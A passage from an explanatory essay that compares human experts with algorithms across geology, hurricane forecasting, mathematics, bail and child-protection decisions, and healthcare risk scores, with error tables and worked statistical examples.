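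The results also suggest that software might help more by flagging areas with almost no data as uninformative than by tracing faults. About 69% of participants highlighted each of the two main fault segments, so software that only traces faults would mostly help with a step that people already do fairly well. Far fewer worked out how the faults had moved. An area with almost no data attracted 62% of participants, and many of them labelled it as gas or as rising salt or mud when it was a small branch of a fault, a mistake that could be expensive for an oil company. Developers could test software that flags such areas on the same image, with the 412 human answers as a baseline.

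Geologists also disagree about real sites. *Sage Hen Flat pluton, California, and Increasing Trust by Communicating Uncertainty* (Shipley, Tikoff and Nelson, 2025) discusses an area with two geological maps that contradict each other about the underground structure.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether they were right, so the evidence about their accuracy is much better. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its maximum sustained wind) up to five days ahead.

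Forecasters start from many models. Some solve the equations of atmospheric physics, and others rely on statistics from past storms. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the center combines them into a consensus. The simplest consensus is an average, which lets opposite errors cancel. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far east and another 40 miles too far west, the average is only 10 miles too far east. A more elaborate consensus, HCCA, weights models by past performance and is designed to correct their usual biases. The forecasters then decide which guidance best suits the storm.

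Google DeepMind's model starts from a snapshot of the global atmosphere and predicts, step by step, how the weather and the storm will develop over the next 15 days, without solving physical equations. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. In 2026 the model produced 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50 the year before. It uses data at a resolution of 28 kilometres, far coarser than that of the specialised models forecasters use for intensity, and its developers do not fully understand why it performs so well at that resolution.

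Cangialosi and colleagues compared the model's average scenario with the official forecasts for the same storms and times in 2025. Track errors are in nautical miles and intensity errors in knots.

| Average error in 2025 | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, official | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic track, DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, official | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
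| Eastern Pacific track, DeepMind | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic intensity, official | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic intensity, DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, official | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, DeepMind | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the forecasters did at most lead times. For intensity, the two were about equal in the Atlantic, and the forecasters were better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same storms, so one unusual storm could shift them.

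DeepMind's model continued to lead on track forecasts in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported results for the Atlantic and Pacific combined up to 6 September. The model's track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts at five days, while its intensity errors were about the same. HCCA had the best intensity forecasts.

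Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October, fitted this pattern. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that two leading physics-based systems put the landfall too far west and at least a day late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. However, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) found that it predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's blended forecast. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, according to *Hurricane season wrap-up* (NOAA, 2026), so the 2026 results are much stronger evidence about Pacific hurricanes than Atlantic ones.

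### What forecasters still add

These figures compare a machine with people who had access to AI forecasts. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that it began using AI models in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its consensus aids in 2026 (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The official forecasters could therefore see the model that beat them. Their track forecasts would have been more accurate on average if they had copied it, though nobody could have known in advance that a model in its first season would perform best.

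Part of the gap is deliberate. A model's forecasts can change widely from one run to the next, and forecasters prefer to adjust gradually so that officials planning an evacuation don't get a different answer every six hours. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this, according to Local 10. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around while the official ones moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. It is unclear how much of the 30% gap comes from this preference.

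Forecasters also need to know which of a model's predictions to distrust. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model was excellent at predicting hurricane tracks but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes the poor intensity forecasts to coarse training data, which led the model to weaken hurricanes too quickly. Forecasters who know this would use the model only for track.

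But a formula can also learn to weigh models, as HCCA does. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official track forecasts beat HCCA at seven of eight lead times. That advantage may have come from DeepMind's model rather than from human judgement, because the forecasters could already see its output, while the center did not add it to any consensus aid until 2026.

The case for human judgement is stronger in working out what a storm looks like now. An algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to determine a storm's structure, Brown told AFP. This part of the job is the closest to a geologist's, and forecast errors measure it only indirectly. One indirect measure is how well forecasts detect rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the models that Cangialosi and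 colleagues compared them with, though DeepMind's model was unavailable for most of that period. Local 10 reported that in 2025 the DeepMind model's scenarios gave the best warning of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but performed poorly at shorter range. Fresh observations of the storm's core probably matter most at short range.

Specialists also supply the ground truth. After each season, they review the evidence and draw a "subjectively smoothed" track for every storm, and the center scores all forecasts against these tracks. Google's training data included similar expert-curated records.

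Finally, forecasters issue watches and warnings. The center issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge, and a warning about 36 hours before. Its director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that forecasters use their expertise to translate a forecast into the hazards people will face. This work is valuable, but it is mostly deciding and communicating, so it is weak evidence that people are better at interpreting the storm itself.

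### Feedback and data

Human experts are good at knowing which structures are possible, as claimed, but much less good at picking the true one from ambiguous evidence. Most geologists misread the seismic image, and forecasters now predict a storm's track less accurately than a model does, although they remain competitive on intensity.

Fast feedback probably explains some of the difference between the two fields. The center issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025, and its forecasters could check each one within five days. Its Atlantic track errors at one to three days have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. A geologist may wait years for a drill hole or never get one, so it is not very surprising that 15 years of experience made no difference in the seismic experiment. The machine also benefited from plentiful data, because Google could train it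 on thousands of storms with known paths. Confirmed answers about structures deep underground are scarce and expensive.

This explanation is incomplete. Brennan credits better models and observations from satellites and aircraft for the improvement in intensity forecasts, so learning from mistakes was not the only reason forecasters became more accurate. Feedback on track and intensity forecasts also comes equally fast, from the same storms, yet DeepMind's model is clearly ahead only on track. Large air currents steer a storm, while its strength depends on small-scale processes around its core, which are harder to observe and model.

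Geologists have that problem nearly everywhere they work. With faster feedback, they would learn which structures are common in a region and make better guesses, but they would still need a different kind of measurement, such as a drill hole, to tell apart two buried spheres with identical gravity readings.

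## Finding patterns in many variables at once

Exploration companies already have more kinds of measurement than anyone can look at together. Caers says people are good at spotting patterns when there are few variables and bad at it when there are many. Part of this claim is arithmetic, so it is easier to check than the claims about hypotheses and interpretation.

### From one plot to 230,300

A plot of magnesium oxide against nickel has two dimensions, because two numbers fix the position of each sample. Adding copper makes the plot three-dimensional, and a geologist can rotate it on a screen. There is no axis left for a fourth element, though colour can represent it. Data are high-dimensional when each sample has many more measurements than anyone can plot at once.

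A laboratory that measures 50 elements gives the geologist 1,225 pairs to plot. The number of sets of four is

$$\binom{50}{4} = \frac{50 \times 49 \times 48 \times 47}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 230{,}300$$

At a minute each, checking every pair of variables would take about 20 hours, and checking every set of four would take about two years of full-time work. Geologists therefore plot the pairs they already know to be informative. This works as long as every important pattern is at least partly visible in one of those pairs.

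Some patterns leave no trace in any pair. Suppose a site has four kinds of rock sample, all equally common (the example is invented):

| Kind of sample | Copper | Sulphur | Arsenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Low |
| B | High | High | Low |
| C | High | Low | High |
| D | Low | High | High |

When any two of arsenic, copper and sulphur are plotted, all four combinations of high and low appear equally often, so the two elements look unrelated. Plotting all three makes it obvious that the number of high readings is always even, so any two readings determine the third. A sample with high arsenic but low copper and sulphur would break this rule and be worth checking, even though every pair of its readings is ordinary.

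The same construction with four elements produces a pattern that can't be seen in any three of them. A search that started with the most promising pairs and added one element at a time would therefore miss it. In real rocks, most patterns among several elements probably show up faintly in at least one pair, but how many important ones don't is an open question. Caers expects algorithms to find new relationships among four or more variables, but this is still a prediction.

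### Chance findings and held-out data

A computer can test all 230,300 sets, but running that many tests can produce many false alarms. Suppose a test raises a false alarm on pure noise once in every 1,000 tries. Testing the pairs would produce about one false alarm, and testing the sets of four would produce about 230. If the data also contained ten real patterns and the test caught them all, only about 4% of the findings would be real.

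Chance findings also tend to cluster, because many sets share elements. One odd batch of arsenic readings could produce dozens of findings that seem to support each other.

The geologist could keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5% by lowering the false-alarm rate for each test to about one in 4.6 million. But with a few hundred samples, weak but real patterns would rarely pass such a strict test.

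The usual alternative is held-out data. The data scientist sets some samples aside before the search and uses them only to retest the patterns it finds. At the original rate of one in 1,000, an average of 0.23 of the 230 chance findings would pass the retest. The retest is no longer independent if a researcher checks a pattern against the held-out samples, dislikes the result, adjusts the model and checks again, because those samples have then become part of the search.

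In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied how judges in a North Carolina county decide whom to jail before trial. They took unusual care to test their findings on unseen data. They trained their models on 22,696 cases and used another 9,604 to measure performance while they wrote the article. They left a further 19,009 untouched until a journal had accepted it, and the main findings held up on those cases.

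When they divided the cases, they put all of a person's arrests in the same group, since a model that had already seen a face might recognise it. The untouched cases also included everything from the last six months, when judges jailed 15.2% of defendants, compared with 23.5% in the other untouched cases. Including those months meant the test could expose a model that only worked under old conditions. The geological equivalent would be to hold out whole drill holes or districts, because two samples from neighbouring metres of core are nearly copies of each other. Caers complains that people often train a model in one area and apply it in another without testing whether it still works there.

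### Patterns that experts had missed

In a well-known example from medicine, an algorithm picks up subtle signs in an electrocardiogram that someone is about to have a heart attack. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite this work by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who used machine learning to examine whether doctors miss diagnoses because their attention is limited.

When a doctor and an algorithm disagree about whom to test, it is hard to tell which is right. The doctor may have overlooked something, or may have noticed something missing from the record, such as how ill the patient looked. The hospital also gets test results only for the patients it tests, so comparing the two fairly requires following what happens to the others.

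Ludwig and Mullainathan's other medical example is a model that predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. The knees apparently had physical defects that medicine does not yet understand, but the researchers could not identify them. Such a prediction may be useful in a clinic, but surgeons cannot repair a defect that no one has identified, and scientists still have no explanation to test.

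In their own study, they tried to turn a model's pattern into a hypothesis that people could name. US judges decide within a day or two of an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The researchers trained one model on the charge, prior record, age and gender, and another on only the pixels of the mug shot.

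The face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in judges' decisions that the models could predict. But given one jailed and one released defendant, the face model would pick out the jailed one only about 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Still, jailing rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of its predictions, and by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

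The model predicts what judges do, and is no evidence about what defendants will do. Familiar explanations did not account for most of it. Demographic features and four traits from psychology, such as how trustworthy or dominant a face looks, together explained 22.3% of the variation in its predictions. To find out what else it had picked up, the researchers went through five steps:

1. Software altered a face to raise or lower its predicted chance of jail, while changing as little else as possible.
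2. Online participants saw pairs of these faces, guessed which one the model rated as more likely to be jailed, and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%.
3. The participants described the difference in their own words. Many of them named the same feature, how well groomed the person looked.
4. Other participants rated mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the model's predictions.
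5. The researchers held grooming constant and repeated the exercise, which produced a second feature, a heavy or wide face.

Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Jailing rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming and by 7 points for heavy faces. Both patterns were new to staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. In a separate experiment, people playing the judge were more likely to jail defendants whose faces the researchers had randomly altered to look less groomed or less heavy. This is decent evidence that these features affect ordinary people's decisions, but weaker evidence that they affect judges' decisions.

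The researchers deliberately had online workers name the patterns. A researcher who stares at altered faces may read ideas into them, as people do with inkblots, and then nobody can tell whether the idea came from the data. Naming the patterns took no legal expertise, since nearly everyone is an expert on faces. Few online workers could describe how two altered images of drill core differ, so a geological version would probably need several geologists working independently. The method also can't produce a concept that people have no words for, and it depends on someone deciding to collect the right data, in this case mug shots.

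A pattern can be real and easy to name but still useless, because the person making the decision already has the information. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to look for findings in radiology reports that add something to an existing risk score. They define the value of a finding $S$, given a score $Z$, as

$$V = E[\text{best payoff knowing } S \text{ and } Z] - E[\text{best payoff knowing } Z]$$

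where $E$ is an average over cases and the payoff measures how good a decision turns out to be. This definition suits patterns like the one in the rock samples, where arsenic alone gives no information about copper but settles the question once the sulphur reading is known.

To test the method, Guo and colleagues built risk scores for heart problems that left out two relevant findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. The trained model recovered the missing information. The signals also improved people's decisions in a controlled study, but that study was about moderating online content. For radiology, the researchers interviewed two doctors.

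### From knots to open problems

Mathematics is the clearest example of the division of work changing within a few years. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to study knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same when someone pulls the loop into a different shape. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and few results had connected the two kinds.

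The mathematicians suspected an undiscovered connection between geometric and algebraic invariants. They trained a model to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a long list of geometric ones, and it was right far more often than chance would explain. They then calculated how sensitive its predictions were to small changes in each input. Three inputs affected the predictions most, and a second model that used only those three was almost as accurate.

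At this point the mathematicians took over. They combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, which had a simple linear relationship with the signature. They conjectured that for every hyperbolic knot $K$ (one whose surroundings have a particular kind of curved geometry),

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature, vol is a geometric volume, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. In words, the slope stays close to twice the signature, with more room for error in knots of larger volume.

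Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed counterexamples from braids of a special form. They then brought in another invariant that had mattered to the model, the injectivity radius, and proved a revised version:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Held-out data would not have exposed the flaw in the first conjecture, because knots sampled in the same way would have contained the same gap. Finding the flaw required people who knew where a general statement about knots was likely to fail. The model had a narrower role, but the mathematicians learned from it that their hunch was worth pursuing and which three numbers to look at.

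By 2026, AI systems could do much more of this work. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that the number never grows faster than $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ increases.

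For infinitely many values of $n$, the model constructed arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which seems to have little to do with points on a plane. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

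This was a different skill from the one in the knot study, because the model produced the whole argument rather than searching a dataset for a correlation to pass on to someone.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, so success on one famous problem does not mean success on most. But apparent limits have not lasted long. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), said that the most notable results proved by language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples.

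In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude together found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a general statement about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, which moved from an easier setting to one where two ideas might be combined. By his account, Claude supplied a key step near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of code and came without an explanatory paper. Two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day.

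These results count against the premise that human and machine strengths are stable enough to plan around. In 2021 the model found the pattern, and mathematicians formed the conjecture, refuted it, repaired it and proved the result. If a company had built its research programme around that split, five years later it would have been reserving several jobs for people that a machine could do. Machines are still as strong at searching many variables as they were in 2021, but fewer jobs now depend on human strengths.

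Mathematicians still had plenty to do in 2026. Thomas Bloom had collected and clarified Erdős's scattered problems, which AI companies then worked on. People substantially improved the unit distance result within weeks, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's website, told Quanta Magazine that AI systems are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but that the proofs he writes up are simpler and more general than theirs. Noga Alon, however, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them.

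Geology will probably change more slowly. Davies and colleagues warn that their method needs large datasets that researchers can generate at will, and a company can't create new ore deposits to get more training data.

### Shortcuts

A pattern can hold up in every test on held-out data and still reflect something other than what the model is meant to detect. In a hypothetical example from Ludwig and Mullainathan, every photo of a dog was taken outdoors and every photo of a cat indoors. A model trained on these photos could learn to recognise lawns and carpets instead of the animals, and would then do badly on more representative photos.

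Hospital markings on X-rays could mislead a model in the same way. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of chest X-rays, and 40% of patients at the first have pneumonia but only 5% at the second. A model that reads only the hospital's marking would rank a sick patient above a healthy one about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, it would do no better than chance. The model would get the same overall score on held-out X-rays from these two hospitals because they carry the same markings, but testing it on X-rays from a third hospital would reveal the problem.

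A radiologist could also catch this mistake, but only if they could see what the model relies on, which a list of correct and incorrect diagnoses might not show. The sensitivity calculation from the knot study would help, because anyone who knows anatomy would recognize that the model should not be highly sensitive to the corner of the image with the marking.

### Smoothed mineral maps

In mineral exploration, people often create false patterns themselves before any algorithm runs. Caers describes a project to predict heavy rare earth elements. The borehole samples were 15 centimetres long, while the airborne readings came from flight lines 100 metres apart. To compare the two, analysts fill the gaps between flight lines with smoothly varying estimates. Here, the resulting map had only about half the variance of the actual readings because it lacked their local ups and downs.

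The lost variance inflates correlations. A correlation is

$$r = \frac{\text{cov}(x,y)}{s_x s_y}$$

where cov measures how far two quantities vary together and each $s$ is a standard deviation, the square root of a variance. If smoothing halves the variance of the airborne data and leaves the covariance alone, a correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.57. Analysts may also average the borehole results to match the coarser map. If this halves their variance too, the correlation reaches 0.80, although nobody has learned anything new about the rock. A drill then meets the rock at its original scale, where the relationship is as weak as before.

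Smoothing also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Two unrelated quantities measured at 1,000 independent points typically show a correlation of about 0.03 by chance, so a correlation of 0.2 would be strong evidence of a real relationship. But if the 1,000 map cells are estimates from only 25 independent readings, chance correlations of about 0.2 are normal. A test that treats every cell as a separate observation will produce false alarms far more often than its stated rate.

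Pooling data from different zones can mislead in a similar way. If one zone is richer in both nickel and magnesium, a combined plot slopes upwards even when the two elements are unrelated within each zone.

Caers blames these errors for a significant number of false positives on current maps of mineral potential, but gives no count. Caers suggests simulating many versions of the map that match every reading exactly and vary as much between flight lines as the readings do. A correlation that appears in the smooth map but disappears in the simulated ones came from the smoothing.

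Detailed maps can still be useful when someone checks them on the ground. During fieldwork in northern Canada, an algorithm updated a map with a resolution of 30 centimetres, and several of the areas it highlighted on the ninth day contained nickel, copper and cobalt. Caers doesn't report how many highlighted areas contained none of these metals.

### Errors that experts catch and errors they miss

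Experts are good at catching patterns that conflict with what they know. A geologist can object that two pooled zones formed in different ways, and a radiologist can point out that a marking is not a symptom. Experts also know what others have already found. In December 2025, two AI enthusiasts announced that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

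Experts are much worse at catching chance findings, because they can usually think of a reason why a pattern makes sense. Ludwig and Mullainathan show how easily this happens with a simple calculation. If an ore-bearing sample and a barren one each have 50 measurements that are either high or low, and only one measurement matters, the two samples will differ on about 25 of them. A geologist who knows the area could probably build a plausible explanation around several of the 24 or so that are irrelevant. More samples and held-out data reduce this problem, but more expertise may only make the explanations more convincing.

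A geologist may see nothing wrong with a smoothed map because it looks plausible. According to Caers, specialists in mining statistics have known since at least the 1970s that data at different scales differ in variance, yet the mistake of ignoring this remains common. The volume of AI output is also becoming a problem. Bloom complains of AI-generated mathematics papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

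Expert review can also reject patterns that are real. The defence lawyers' colleagues had never thought that grooming or heavy faces might influence judges, so a panel of them might well have dismissed both. A geologist who can veto any unfamiliar pattern will tend to remove the ones that justified the search. It seems better to ask the geologist what else should be true if the pattern is real, and which result would disprove it. For a pattern in drill samples, the geologist could first check stored core from a part of the deposit that the search never used, which costs far less than drilling a new hole.

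## Cognitive bias in experts and in their data

A geologist who rejects every unfamiliar pattern will keep making mistakes in the same direction. Caers lists avoiding cognitive bias among the things people do badly, and hopes that algorithms will help. An algorithm applies the same formula to every case, but people decide what it should predict and produce most of the records it learns from, so it can learn their bias from the data.

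### Bias and noise

Bias is systematic error, which pushes judgements the same way each time. Noise is inconsistency, either between experts who see the same case or in one expert from day to day. Suppose a rock sample contains 3% copper. A biased geologist always estimates 4%. A noisy one says 2% half the time and 4% the other half. Both are wrong by one percentage point every time, but averaging the noisy geologist's estimates gives the right answer, and averaging the biased geologist's estimates still gives 4%. In general,

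$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors.

Noise is common in official decisions. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites research that found unjustified variation in immigration, benefits and food inspection, both between officials and in the same official's decisions over time. Nobody sees this noise until several people judge the same case.

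### Three biases in working specialists

Anchoring happens when people shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter. Before deciding, the participants set the prosecutor's demand by rolling dice loaded to total three or nine. Those who rolled nine gave sentences of about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled three.

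Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found signs of it in the records of bail judges in a large American city. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less skilled judges were much more likely to jail other defendants who were low-risk on paper, although the case revealed almost nothing about them. The evidence is observational, but it concerns real decisions.

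Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias* (Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2011), 75 psychiatrists received a case, made a preliminary diagnosis and could then request more information. Only 13% looked mainly for information that supported their diagnosis, but 70% of those ended up with the wrong one, compared with 27% of those who looked mainly for contrary information. The 13% was about ten people, and they chose how to search, so the difference in accuracy may have other causes. Medical students showed the bias about twice as often, which suggests that training or experience helps.

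### Simple rules and expert judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies it covered, the rule did as well as the clinicians or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6–16%.

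Research on offenders supports the same conclusion. Cohen, in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, describes more than 60 years of evidence that unstructured professional judgement predicts less well than statistical tools. Medical diagnosis is a partial exception, because simple diagnostic rules have rarely beaten doctors in the few direct comparisons.

A rule can win without containing any knowledge that the expert lacks. Suppose a rule answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases. An expert follows the same rule, but departs from it in one case in five because of tiredness or mood. In those cases the expert is right only when the rule is wrong, which is 20% of the time. The expert's overall accuracy is therefore

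$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

or 68%. Consistency alone is worth 12 percentage points here. It does nothing about bias, because a rule with a bad formula will repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

When there are only two possible answers, an expert who overrides a rule improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the rule is right 80% of the time, the expert has to be quite good at choosing when to override it.

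### Broken legs

Meehl described a case in which an expert should override an equation. The equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg, and no sensible person would still rely on the equation. A broken leg is decisive, but it is so rare that the data used to build the equation may contain no examples.

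Experts tend to see reasons to override a prediction where there are none. Many tools that rate offenders' risk let the assessor change the rating. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of this practice. Among offenders whose ratings were changed, the original ratings placed a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 67.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The changed ratings did so only 59.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The tool therefore predicted reoffending better than the assessors did, even for the people they thought it had misjudged. Assessors may have made some of the changes out of caution about serious offences rather than to improve the prediction.

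Bail judges did poorly too, though some were much better than others. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They could observe misconduct only among released defendants, so they estimated the rest by comparing strict and lenient judges who received cases more or less at random. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better to override it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

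The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, so some cases did contain useful information that the algorithm missed. These judges had about as many years of experience as their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not consider. The less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

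### Overrides in child protection

Child-protection call screeners hear things about a family that no database contains, so their work is a promising place to look for broken legs, facts missing from a model's data that justify overriding its prediction. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's administrative records. The score reflects the chance that the agency will remove a child from home or that someone will report the child again. When the predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated.

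After the launch, a software fault made some database queries return zeros, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how staff had responded. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent investigators to almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest.

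Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

This is encouraging, but it isn't quite Meehl's exception, because the screeners could still open the correct records and were using facts that the formula was supposed to contain. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and newer staff might lack the habit of reading the file. The result also doesn't prove that anyone noticed a faulty score, because a screener who ignored the score and read the file would have produced the same pattern. Some of that probably happened, since staff investigated the riskiest families at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. But they didn't ignore the tool completely. The investigation rate for families who met the threshold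 for mandatory investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

It is also unclear whether the screeners were more accurate than the tool overall. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, reran an earlier study after the county sent them corrected data. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and screeners using it for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners, and the researchers no longer think they can say which is more accurate. Investigations also change what happens to a family, which makes it hard to check a prediction about that family afterwards.

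Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran one with 4,681 children in another county, where teams of social workers could consult a similar score for some families but not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose teams had the score. Teams with the score didn't investigate more often, even for high-scoring children. They seem to have used other information to choose better which children to investigate, since those they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often, so the score may have let them spend less time on family history and more on the current report.

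The law ruled out a group in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have done, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The teams still did slightly better under realistic assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other field studies are mixed:

- Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.
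- Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Staff with the score investigated fewer low-risk families, but the effect was small and faded over time. Vaithianathan helped to develop tools of this kind, so bias in their favour is an unlikely explanation for such a modest result.
- Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score. They found only two instances of staff changing a decision because of a high score. When staff disagreed with a score, they tended to say that it relied too heavily on the family's past.

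That complaint is often fair, because these scores leave out what the caller has just said. This omission may also explain why discretion has done better in child protection than in rating offenders, since a screener has relevant information that the score lacks about every family, not just in rare cases. But if staff treat every disagreement with the score as a justified exception, they can never use it to correct their own errors.

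### How human bias returns through the data

US hospitals use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital they studied automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

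The developers wanted the algorithm to find patients who needed care, but trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. This choice of target caused the error; the algorithm did not use race as an input. Sicker patients cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poverty, distrust and discrimination keep people from getting treatment. An algorithm that predicts costs correctly will therefore tend to rank Black patients below equally sick White patients.

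A standard check would have missed this because the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Better cost data or a more powerful model would not have fixed the problem.

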